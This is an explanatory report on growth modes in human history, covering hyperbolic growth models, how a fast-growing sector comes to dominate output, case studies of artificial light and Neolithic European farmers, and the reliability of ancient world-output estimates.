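# Growth modes in human history, and whether a new growing force could come to dominate the world's activity

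## What the claim is and the terms it needs

A growth mode is a long period in which an economy grows at a roughly constant rate, together with the process that sets that rate. Some economists and forecasters divide human history into a handful of such modes, each far faster than the one before, and ask whether another could follow. They usually measure growth by gross world product (GWP), the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GWP rises when there are more people and when each person produces more, so it can measure growth both in the ancient world, where nearly all growth went into population, and in the modern one, where much of it has gone into income per person.

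People lived by foraging until farming began roughly 10,000 years ago, and modern industry is only about 200 years old, according to the rough dates in Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes). World output grew faster at each stage. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in gross world product (GWP) first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates an economy takes about 2,300 years, 230 years and 23 years to double. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. That is about fifteen and a half doublings in 12,000 years, and the most recent one took 19 years. Since about 1900, though, income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year.

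### The claim in four steps

The idea that a new growing force could come to dominate the world's activity rests on four steps:

1. Long-run growth reflects a few underlying processes.
2. Each new process grew faster than the economy it started in.
3. It kept its own pace as it became large, and so pulled the growth of the whole economy up to its own rate.
4. Another process of this kind is possible.

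*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) is the closest source for this reasoning. This economics paper models world product as a few exponential processes, one overtaking another. Each step in the reasoning can fail even if the others hold, so it helps to know what each failure would look like.

The first step requires that only a handful of the thousands of large changes in economic history were fundamental, and that the rest were either irrelevant or more or less bound to happen, at about that time and scale, once the fundamental processes were under way. The step is false if there was only ever one process, a feedback that made the world economy grow faster as it got bigger, with no distinct breaks. Karnofsky thinks a future growth explosion is plausible on either reading, though he finds the case somewhat weaker if history is a series of separate modes. It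 is weaker because a series of modes gives only two or three transitions to generalise from, whereas a single smooth curve can be extended, at least on paper. Cold Takes also concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the next transition to keep to the pattern.

The second step fails if the whole economy sped up together, with no small, fast-growing part beforehand. Hanson has some evidence of such a part for farming, because the populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before farming took over. For industry, his candidate is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. Hanson calls this only weakly suggestive, which seems right, because so many things were growing in 1750 that a search for one with the right doubling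 time was likely to succeed.

Most candidates fail at the third step. Fast growth inside a slow economy is common, but Hanson observes that fast processes almost always slow down as the size of the total economy comes to limit them, and that they very rarely change the economy enough to raise the overall growth rate. By his account, computer hardware performance had doubled every one to two years for decades, while income per person in the leading countries kept growing at about 2% a year. Anyone proposing a candidate therefore has to explain why it would keep growing quickly once it was no longer small.

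The fourth step concerns the future, and it could be false even if the other three describe the past correctly. Hanson allows that the world may be approaching fundamental limits, in which case no faster mode is possible. A faster mode could also be possible but far off. A fifth-century farmer could have been right that something faster than farming was possible, when industry was still more than a thousand years away.

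In Hanson's paper, a mode dominates when it contributes the largest part of world product. This report uses "dominate" in that sense: a process *accounts for most activity* when the work it does earns more than half of world income. Someone *controls* a process if they can decide what it does, who may use it and whether it stops. They *own* it if they have the legal right to its earnings and to sell it. These three don't always go together. In a country of tenant farmers, farming accounts for most activity, but landlords own the land, and a king may be able to overrule both landlords and tenants. An army that costs 2% of national output can take control of a government. Similarly, machines could one day do the work that earns most of the world's income while pension funds own them and managers and governments decide what they do. Whether that arrangement would last needs a separate argument,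 because a forecast of the machines' share of output doesn't settle it.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the increase over a year divided by the size at the start of the year. Growth is exponential when this rate stays the same however large the quantity becomes. The doubling time then stays the same too, and a short rule gives it:

doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate

An economy's doubling time is roughly ln 2, or about 0.693, divided by its annual growth rate. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows at 3% doubles in about 23. The rule is exact for growth that compounds continuously and a good approximation for small annual rates, but it is less accurate for large ones. Davidson uses the term "explosive growth" for GWP growth above 30% a year. At 30%, the rule gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, while the true figure with annual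 compounding is 2.6.

In growth economics, "exponential" growth means growth at a constant rate, though in everyday speech the word often just means "very fast". Exponential growth can be extremely slow, as it may have been for most of prehistory. The important contrast is with growth whose rate rises. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and double in the first 20 years. The one growing exponentially keeps doubling every 20 years. The other takes 14 years to double again, then 10, then 7.

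| Year | Doubles every 20 years | Doublings take 20, 14, 10 and 7 years | Average growth rate of the accelerating quantity since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 3.5% |
| 34 | 3.2 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 44 | 4.6 | 8 | 6.9% |
| 51 | 5.9 | 16 | 9.9% |

For the first 20 years, the two quantities have the same doubling time. By year 51, the accelerating one is almost three times as large as the other and growing almost three times as fast. Its growth is faster than exponential, which many papers call superexponential.

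The quickest way to tell exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth is to plot it on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced. Exponential growth is then a straight line, and faster-than-exponential growth bends upward. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* plots world population from year 0 to 1970 and world output up to 2000 this way, and finds a strong upward bend in both. This rules out a single exponential for the whole period, but several in succession could still fit, because a chain of straight lines, each steeper than the last, also bends upward.

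### Growth that rises with size

The simplest equation for growth of this kind ties the growth rate to the size already reached:

growth rate = s × size^B

The constant s sets the overall speed of growth. The scale exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the economy's size. If B is 0, the rate is s at every size, so growth is exponential. If B is above 0, a bigger economy has a higher growth rate.

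When B = 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Scott Alexander's blog essay *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) gives an example. A population of 100 million in the year 1 grows to 200 million in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. The next doublings take about 62 years, 31 years, 16 years and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit before the year 2000, so the population becomes infinite by that date.

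Smaller values of B give the same result more gradually. Each time the size doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B, and the next doubling takes 2^-B times as long as the last. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55 from GWP since 10,000 BCE. With that value each doubling takes 2^-0.55, or about 68%, of the time of the one before. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, all of them together take

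1 + 0.68 + 0.47 + 0.32 + … = 1 / (1 − 2^-0.55) ≈ 3.2

units. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.2 times the length of the first. With a first doubling of 20 years, that comes to 63 years.

Some authors write the same equation for the yearly increase rather than the growth rate, as increase = k × size^r. Here r = 1 + B, so a threshold for runaway growth at r = 1 is the same as one at B = 0. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds the same threshold in a model where ideas arrive at random. Growth runs to infinity almost surely if r is above 1, and never does if r is 1 or less.

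### What the infinity means

In mathematics, a singularity is only a property of an equation, the point at which a quantity would become infinite in finite time. Writers on the future of machine intelligence have borrowed the word for all sorts of turning points, "often with an almost mystical undertone" (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

The equation stops making sense as it approaches its singularity. With B = 0.55 and a first doubling of 20 years, as before, the eleventh doubling takes a little over five months and the twenty-first takes less than four days. When the twenty-first begins, the economy is a million times its original size, and it is supposed to double again in less time than it takes to grow a crop or put up a building, let alone raise a child. Something the equation leaves out must have taken over long before then. Population has an especially obvious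 limit, since people can only have children so fast.

The best-known case is a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted such a curve to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that they didn't mean the date entirely seriously. As of October 2026, that date is five weeks away and the world population is about 8 billion. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and, according to Roodman in 2020, had since fallen by half.

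The date of the singularity also depends a good deal on the data and the curve. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola, the curve that the equation produces when B is above 0, reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's median date is 2047. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) fits a slightly different accelerating curve to population up to 1700 and gets the year 3130; on that curve the world would now hold about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the actual number. A Slate Star Codex essay says that an economist in ancient Egypt or medieval Burgundy, given the data of his own time, would already have predicted infinity for around the early 21st century. The 3130 result makes that claim of a stable date look too strong, though it does not flatly contradict it, because the essay is about output and the fit is about population.

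The equation can still be useful. Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models expects the infinity to happen. Their users claim that the curve fits better than an equally simple alternative over some period, which may cover an enormous range of sizes even if it is short in years. People likewise use exponential models of bacterial growth even though these models predict that bacteria would eventually bury the Earth. Roodman similarly takes an infinity as a sign that the model loses accuracy beyond a certain point, where some factor that it could safely neglect before begins to matter.

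One such factor is delay. The equation assumes that each gain feeds back into further growth at once, but in practice inventions take time to spread and factories take time to build. Ord shows that if each trip around the feedback loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, there can be no singularity, however large the gain on each trip. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* reaches the same result for any fixed delay and finds that the number of digits in the quantity grows exponentially instead. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every ten years goes to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in forty years. It grows faster at every step but remains finite at every date.

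## How a small, fast-growing part comes to make up most of the whole

A small part of an economy can come to make up nearly all of it simply by growing faster than the rest for long enough. Suppose that total output is the sum of a new process of size x and an old one of size y, and that each grows at its own constant rate, g_x and g_y. The ratio of new to old then grows at the difference between the two rates:

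growth rate of x/y = g_x − g_y

The new process's share of the total, x / (x + y), follows an S-shaped curve. While x is tiny, the share is almost the same as the ratio x / y, so it grows exponentially. Once x is larger than y, the share grows more slowly and levels off towards 100%.

In a short interval the new part adds g_x times its size to the total and the old part adds g_y times its size. Dividing by the total gives the growth rate of the whole:

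growth of total = share × g_x + (1 − share) × g_y

The growth rate of the whole is the average of the old and new parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of the whole. It stays close to the old part's rate while the new part is small, even if the new part is growing much faster.

A sector that starts at 0.1% of an economy and doubles every two years grows at ln 2 / 2, or 34.7% a year, with continuous compounding (41% if growth compounds once a year). If everything else grows at 3% a year, the ratio of the sector to the rest of the economy grows at 31.7% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

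| Year | Share of the new sector | Growth of the whole economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 1% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 10% | 6.2% |
| 22 | 50% | 18.8% |
| 29 | 90% | 31.5% |

Total growth doesn't reach 4% until year 11, halfway to the date when the new sector makes up half the economy. Someone who followed only the total would notice very little in the first decade. Growth then triples between year 15 and year 22.

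The sector's starting share affects the timing much less than the gap between the growth rates does. If the sector started at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, every date after the first in the table would come only about seven years later. But if it doubled every ten years, it would need about 176 years, rather than 22, to go from 0.1% to half.

Growth also changes late and abruptly in Hanson's illustration of a possible future mode. The new mode raises the economy's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in one year and by 6% the next, which is the first year anyone would notice.

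Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did a rough version of this calculation when discussing Ben Garfinkel's essay on long-run growth. He imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points a year to total growth, and one to two years later it adds about 10. The first figure is consistent with the share law, by which a tenth of the economy growing at 35% to 69% a year contributes 3.5 to 6.9 points. Christiano thought this scenario was reasonably plausible. He also thought it probably wouldn't produce a "fast takeoff", as he defined the term, if the numbers were realistic and the automated part still depended on the rest of the economy.

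But a trade's share can follow an S-curve without any change in the economy's growth. Suppose a trade expands only by hiring people away from other trades, and they produce no more in their new jobs than in their old ones. Its share could follow the same curve from 0.1% to 90% while the economy kept growing at 3%. The trade's own growth would have to fall towards 3% as it ran out of people to hire. One has to look at the growth of the total to tell this case from a real change of pace.

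### When the new part can't simply replace the old

Adding x and y assumes that a unit of the new output is always worth the same as a unit of the old, however plentiful either becomes. That is a strong assumption. A hundred times as much grain isn't worth a hundred times as much to people who have run out of water. Hanson's second model relaxes it by combining the two processes as

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

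where a, the substitution power, measures how easily x replaces y. When a = 1 this is ordinary addition.

Suppose that each unit earns what one more unit would add to the total, as it would in a competitive market. The price of a unit of x relative to a unit of y is then (x/y)^(a−1). Multiplying by the relative quantity, x/y, gives the ratio of what the two processes earn:

share of new / share of old = (x/y)^a

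This ratio grows at a × (g_x − g_y). Total growth is still the average of the two growth rates, now weighted by these shares of earnings. When a equals 1, both results reduce to the simple ones above.

The table shows what happens when the new process grows to ten times its previous size relative to the old one.

| Substitution power (a) | Relative price of a unit of the new | Earnings of the new relative to the old |
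| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unchanged | 10 times as high |
| 0.5 | About a third of what it was | About 3 times as high |
| 0 | A tenth of what it was | Unchanged |
| −1 | A hundredth of what it was | A tenth of what they were |

If a is above 0, the price falls more slowly than the quantity rises, so the faster process's share of the total grows until it is nearly everything. If a is below 0, the price falls faster than the quantity rises, so the faster process's share shrinks towards zero, and faster growth makes it shrink sooner. At exactly 0 the formula divides by zero, so economists use its standard limiting case, in which x and y are each raised to a fixed power and multiplied together, and the shares stay constant.

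Whether a new force could come to account for most activity therefore depends on the sign of a. If a is negative, no growth rate is high enough. In the earlier example, the sector took 22 years to go from 0.1% to half of the economy. With a = 0.5 it takes 44 years, and with a = 0.1 it takes 218. But if a is −0.5 and the sector starts with half of the economy's earnings, its share falls to a tenth in 14 years, even though it still doubles every two years. Total growth drops from 18.8% to 6.2% over those years and continues down towards 3%, because the slow part of the economy now limits total growth.

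Hanson calls modes complements when a is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. This distinction is useful for judging how sudden a transition is, but the faster-growing mode comes to dominate whenever a is above 0. At a = 0.5, for example, more of one mode makes each unit of the other more valuable, yet the faster one still takes over. Both of Hanson's fitted values are above 0: 2.4 for farming against hunting, and 0.094, only slightly above, for industry against farming.

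The sign of a also matters for Christiano's example. An automated sector that is "a tenth of the economy" earns a tenth of total income. To reach that share from a much smaller one, it must have produced more without its prices falling in proportion, so growth in its physical output, however fast, would not have been enough by itself.

### Artificial light, which grew fast and stayed small

Artificial light is a good test because the records are long and the product is easy to measure. Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World’s Appetite for Light*, assembled estimates of light use, prices and incomes over three centuries and six continents. Light is measured in lumen-hours, or brightness multiplied by time. The last column of the table is their British figure for use times price, divided by income per person. All money is in 2005 US dollars.

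| Year | Lumen-hours used per person | Price per million lumen-hours | Share of income spent on light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1700 | 580 | $29,253 | 0.9% |
| 1750 | 600 | $29,386 | 0.8% |
| 1800 | 2,740 | $14,847 | 1.7% |
| 1850 | 12,880 | $1,386 | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 267,000 | $520 | 2.1% |
| 1950 | 5.0 million | $21 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 46.4 million | $2.10 | 0.3% |

Between 1700 and 2000, the use of light per person in Britain rose about 80,000-fold. Britain's total use of light grew at about 4.4% a year, while its economy grew at about 1.6%. If a unit of light had been worth as much in 2000 as in 1700, the average person's light would have cost about $1.36 million a year, or 45 times their income. Adding that to the rest of the economy would have made lighting about 98% of the total. In fact, lighting's share varied between 0.3% and 2.1% and ended lower than it began.

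Tsao and colleagues found that people spend about 0.72% of GDP on light, ranging from 0.39% to 1.30% across the countries and dates in their dataset. They saw no sign that people had as much light as they wanted. Use kept rising in step with income and with the fall in price, but the falling price kept spending small. A sector that makes up 1% of the economy and grows 4.4% a year adds only 0.04 percentage points to total growth.

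These historical figures are rough. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* puts the rise in use per person between 1700 and 2000 at 37,000-fold, less than half of what the table implies. In a newer series in Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, the price of a million lumen-hours falls from about £34,000 in the 1300s to £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices. An error of a factor of two in the use of light wouldn't change the conclusion, because the light a person uses would still be worth many times their income at the old price.

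If light is x and the rest of the economy is y, the change in light's share between 1700 and 2000 gives an a of about −0.12, which would mean that light is slowly losing share. Ending the calculation in 1900 instead gives about +0.17, so light would be slowly gaining share. Tsao and colleagues also tried a looser fit, in which a 10% fall in price raised use by about 9%. This again points to a slightly negative a, but they considered the difference from zero too small to trust given the errors in the data. Even with three centuries of records and an enormous increase in the quantity of light, we can't tell whether a is positive or negative. The sign hardly matters in practice here, because even with a at +0.17 and the same gap in growth rates, light would take about 950 years to grow from 1% of the economy to half.

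### Farmers among foragers in Europe

Farming is a better candidate for a takeover, because food people grow can replace food they find. Farmers from western Anatolia and the Aegean began to move into Europe, where foragers already lived, about 8,600 years ago. Geneticists can use ancient DNA to estimate how much of a person's ancestry came from each group, which gives something close to each group's share of the population.

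Farmers' share of ancestry became large in most places. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) cites evidence that farmer ancestry exceeded 75% across Neolithic Europe. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene*, which covers 94 groups in 16 regions, gives a wider range of about 40% to 98%.

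The share law treats x and y as separate processes, each growing at its own pace. Farming spread across Europe much as the law supposes, mainly because farmers had children who moved on, rather than because foragers copied their neighbours. LaPolice and colleagues simulated individuals who moved across a map of Europe, had children, competed for resources and sometimes learned to farm from farmers nearby. They then looked for the learning rate that best reproduced the ancestry of 618 ancient people. The best fit was about 0.1% a year, which means that at the edge of the expansion only about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year. At that rate, copying made the expansion only about 0.5% faster.

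However, a practice can take over a continent without the descendants of its first practitioners doing so. In the simulations, if foragers had learned farming at several times the actual rate, farming would still have spread mainly through the movement of farmers, but the first farmers' ancestry would hardly have spread beyond the region where they started. This is because foragers who took up farming near the edge of the expansion would have passed on forager ancestry, and their children would have settled much of the next stretch of land. In Europe both farming and the first farmers' ancestry spread widely, so the distinction matters little here, but it would matter where newcomers taught their practice to others more often.

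The farmers also didn't need to drive the foragers out at once to become the majority. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, fitted a different simulation to the genomes of 67 people along the route through the Balkans into central Europe. They estimated that the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure of population size, was about five times the foragers', and that the two groups competed for only about a fifth of their resources. In some places the groups lived alongside each other for thousands of years. If the five-to-one ratio also held for actual numbers, which it probably did only roughly, farmers would have made up about 83% of the people in a shared area even if no forager had left.

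The takeover stalled where farming was a poor replacement for foraging. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* reports on 112 people from the wetlands, rivers and coasts of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. About half of their ancestry still came from foragers three thousand years after forager ancestry had dwindled in most of Europe, probably because the land didn't suit the early farmers' methods. Some local groups took up new ideas without taking in many newcomers. In the formula, the value of a for farming and foraging varies from place to place, depending on what the land will grow.

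So farmers' share of the population changed more or less as the law predicts, but the growth rate of the total population doesn't seem to have. If farmers had kept growing faster as they became the majority, Europe's population should have settled into faster growth.

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly counted radiocarbon dates to test whether population growth sped up with farming, since more people should leave more datable remains. Foragers in what is now Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming, or turning to it, grew at the same long-run rate. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* similarly finds steady exponential growth for Europe and the Near East as a whole, with no lasting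 break from the forager trend. One stretch of about 500 years rises above the trend, and it covers most of the period when farming spread through Europe.

That fits a burst of growth in each place rather than a permanent change in the growth rate. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* uses the proportion of young people among buried skeletons to estimate that populations grew for about 720 years after farming arrived, then stayed relatively stable for nearly a thousand years. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes a boom in most regions after the first farmers came, followed by a decline within a few hundred years, though the overall trend was still upward.

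Radiocarbon counts measure population only indirectly, and a growth rate of 0.04% can't have held for very long before farming. At that rate, a population that reached a billion in 1800 would have numbered only a few people 50,000 years earlier. Growth must have sped up at some point, and Zahid and colleagues suggest that the global climate or human biology governed its pace afterwards. The European evidence fits poorly with the idea that farmers brought a faster growth rate that the whole population then took on. They seem to have brought a higher limit on population, with a few centuries of fast growth as numbers rose towards it.

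### Why fast growers usually slow down

The share law takes growth rates as given, so it can't explain Hanson's observation that fast processes nearly always slow down as they become large. Explaining the slowdown requires looking at where a growing sector gets its inputs and customers.

A sector that makes up 0.1% of the economy can double by attracting another 0.1% of the country's workers, machines and spending, which few people elsewhere would notice. One that makes up 40% would have to attract another 40%, and then couldn't double again in the same way. A sector that starts at 0.1% and grows only by drawing on the rest of the economy can double just under ten times. If it doubles every two years, it reaches that limit in about 20 years. After that, it can grow no faster than the economy as a whole.

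A sector can escape that limit by getting more out of the same inputs, as lighting did. Visualizing Energy attributes the fall in the price of light between 1300 and 2000 to a nearly 1,400-fold gain in efficiency and a tenfold fall in the price of fuel and electricity. The output of light could therefore multiply without absorbing the country's workers and fuel. But when producers need less to make each unit, competition brings the price down, and whether the sector's share rises then depends on a, which was close to zero for light.

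The European farmers ran into a different limit, space. In the simplest model that LaPolice and colleagues use, farmers start with 200 km of a line 3,000 km long. Archaeologists put the actual speed of the expansion at around 1 km a year. At that speed the farmed stretch takes 200 years to double to 400 km, another 400 years to reach 800 km and 800 more to reach 1,600 km. Its growth rate falls from 0.5% a year at the start to 0.05% when it is 2,000 km long. The people at the edge may be multiplying as fast as ever, but they are a shrinking fraction of all farmers, and the land behind them is full.

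To keep growing as fast once it dominates the economy, a new sector has to produce most of what it needs to grow, since little is left outside it to draw on. It also has to keep *a* above zero, so that its output keeps earning more as it becomes plentiful. Farmers could raise more farmers and save seed for the next year's crop, but they couldn't produce more land.

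## Where the figures for the distant past come from

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers estimate the population and how much the average person produced in a year, then multiply the two. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, for example, is 4 million people times $400. The population figure comes from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the $400 is an assumed income at bare subsistence. From the year 1 onwards, Roodman uses income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

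Until about 1500, a series built this way mostly reflects population growth. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) estimates that output doubled about 7.3 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500. Population growth accounts for 6.7 of those doublings, and income per person rose by only about half. Hanson (2000) finds this reassuring, because if people always lived near subsistence, a reasonable estimate of population gives a reasonable estimate of output. But any error in the population figures also produces an error in the output figures.

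### Counting people without a census

More than a dozen authors have published long-run population series since the 1930s, and Roodman notes that their world totals rarely differ by more than 30%. That agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 series De Long uses, took most of his numbers from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Maddison filled gaps from the same atlas. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, is essentially the atlas with better modern data, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry 2023). McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates made decades earlier. De Long warned that the match between the series did not show that they were correct.

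The original estimates often had little data behind them. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the figures before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas "little more than guesses" for most countries. McEvedy and Jones based their figure for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today. Newberry also describes how the demographer John Durand graded a rival series, by Colin Clark, from A to D. Most of Clark's figures got a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using data on the place and period. A modeller who calculates growth from those figures gets back the rate Clark assumed.

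A single population estimate can determine whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. In the usual series, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 5 million in 5000 BCE and 170 million in the year 1. Average growth therefore accelerates greatly, from 0.004% a year in the first 5,000 years to 0.07% in the next 5,000. De Long mentions Kenneth Blaxter's figure for 5000 BCE, which is about eight times everyone else's. With 40 million people in 5000 BCE and the other two figures unchanged, growth would instead have slowed from 0.046% to 0.029%. Blaxter may well be wrong, but the agreement among the other estimates doesn't prove it.

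### The million years before farming

For the time before 10,000 BCE, De Long and Roodman both use three figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey multiplied an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres.

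Hanson dismissed these as old speculations and used two newer figures instead. One, from genetic evidence, was about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE. The other was half a million people, a figure from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss that Hanson assigned to 750,000 BCE.

The swap makes foragers' growth nearly constant instead of accelerating, which is convenient for a model that treats foraging as one steady growth mode. In Deevey's figures, population takes about 233,000 years to double at first, then 158,000, then 58,000 in the last stretch before farming. In Hanson's, the doubling time stays between 220,000 and 250,000 years.

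Roodman found what appears to be an order-of-magnitude error in the Weiss figure. Weiss assumed 0.28 people per square kilometre on 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives about 9.65 million people, not half a million. Roodman wrote to Weiss, who readily supposed that the paper contained a mistake, but it's not obvious which number is wrong. If 9.65 million were right, there would have been more than twice as many people in 750,000 BCE as in 10,000 BCE, and Hanson's steady growth would become a rise followed by a long decline. If half a million were right, the density would be about 0.014 per square kilometre, close to Deevey's. So the error could be in the printed density, and the total could be roughly what Weiss intended.

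Roodman also objects to the genetic figure because it estimates how many people in a breeding population left descendants alive today, and many more people may have been alive at the time. He kept Deevey's numbers because nobody had clearly improved on them. He prefers to fit his model only to the years since 10,000 BCE, partly because language may have changed how growth worked.

### Two ways to guess at incomes

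De Long infers early incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income per person was higher. De Long assumes that the same relation held in earlier times, when people's ability to feed themselves limited their numbers. His table of incomes follows a simple rule, before a further adjustment described below:

income per person ≈ $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

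People are assumed to earn $340 a year when population isn't growing and about $457 when it grows at 0.1% a year. An error in the population figures therefore affects estimated output twice, through the number of people and through their assumed income.

Roodman doubts that a relation from the period when the world was escaping this Malthusian limit also applies to earlier times, when the limit still held. He uses Maddison's incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards, assumes $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and fills the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. This method lowers income when population falls, but historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, from $551 to $541.

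De Long's unadjusted figures rise by 44% over the same century because De Long smooths population growth over three neighbouring intervals, not because of the plague. The income estimate for 1400 therefore depends partly on how fast population grew in the next two centuries.

The choice of income figures noticeably affects the growth rates, even when the population figures are the same. Both columns of the table use De Long's population figures.

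| Period | Output growth with De Long's unadjusted incomes | Output growth with Maddison's incomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.065% a year | 0.041% a year |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.10% a year | 0.14% a year |

With De Long's incomes, growth speeds up by a little over half after the year 1000. With Maddison's, it more than triples.

De Long also adjusts for the benefit of having new kinds of goods, which ordinary output figures don't count. He writes that he would be very unhappy to have his current income but be able to buy only things that existed before 1800. He estimates that about three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800, and on that basis he adds, "somewhat arbitrarily", an extra fourfold increase in income per person between 1800 and 2000.

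The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, starting in 1800. Output grows at 0.62% a year from 1750 to 1800, then from 1800 to 1850 at 0.75% without the adjustment or 1.44% with it. Hanson uses the adjusted version, so his model of distinct growth modes is partly fitted to a jump that De Long assumed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's unadjusted version.

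Roodman leaves out the quadrupling. He argues that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, but he can't measure by how much. An adjustment that starts in 1800 assumes goods didn't improve before then, so it exaggerates the contrast between the periods. It could still make the figures for the last two centuries more accurate.

These choices matter much more for estimating when growth sped up, and how suddenly, than for fitting one curve to the whole period. Roodman's model shows a long-run acceleration with either his output series or De Long's. With both series ending in 2000, switching to De Long's lowered the scale exponent B from 0.595 to 0.517 and moved the median date of the singularity from 2031 to 2022.

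### What newer work has changed

Most of the improvement since 1998 has been in the income estimates, especially for Europe. Roodman's series for France, for example, draws on a 2016 study of wages and prices in original records, including those for work on Chartres Cathedral, and has good coverage from 1280. The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has revised its estimates for many countries. But neither Roodman nor Newberry found a usable world total for the distant past in it. Newberry tried adding up its regions and got odd results, apparently because some parts of the world were missing and the gaps changed over time.

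Our World in Data's world output series, updated in July 2026, combines the Maddison Project's 2023 database with Maddison's own 2010 figures and recent official statistics. The series starts in the year 1, so modellers who need earlier figures still have to use a method like De Long's or Roodman's. Newberry reviewed the options in 2023 and chose De Long's 1998 series without the quadrupling. De Long had said in 2014, when Equitable Growth reprinted the paper, that his thinking on many of the issues had changed and the estimates needed updating.

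Income contributes so little to growth before 1500 that better income estimates can't change the early series much, but better population estimates could. Guinnane complains that research relying on McEvedy and Jones can't benefit from the improved population estimates others have published since 1978.

### How large the errors could be

HYDE gives error ranges for its population figures, but not the probability that the true values fall inside them. This report applies these ranges to the populations in De Long's table.

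| Year | Population | Error range | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | ±100% | 0 to 8 million |
| 1 CE | 170 million | ±75% | 43 to 298 million |
| 1700 | 610 million | ±25% | 458 to 763 million |
| 1900 | 1,625 million | ±5% | 1,544 to 1,706 million |

Growth from the year 1 to 1700 averages 0.075% a year in the central figures. Within these ranges it could be as low as 0.025% or as high as 0.17%.

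To test whether such errors would change his results, Roodman lowered all the output figures, then raised them all, with the largest shifts in the earliest years. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date of the singularity stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is good evidence that the long-run acceleration doesn't depend on the general level of the ancient figures. But the test doesn't cover the case where one figure is too low and its neighbours are about right.

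The most worrying figure is the population estimate for the year 1. In the usual series, population grows at 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and at 0.061% from then until 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times the usual estimate, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and the acceleration disappears. An error of that size is well within HYDE's range.

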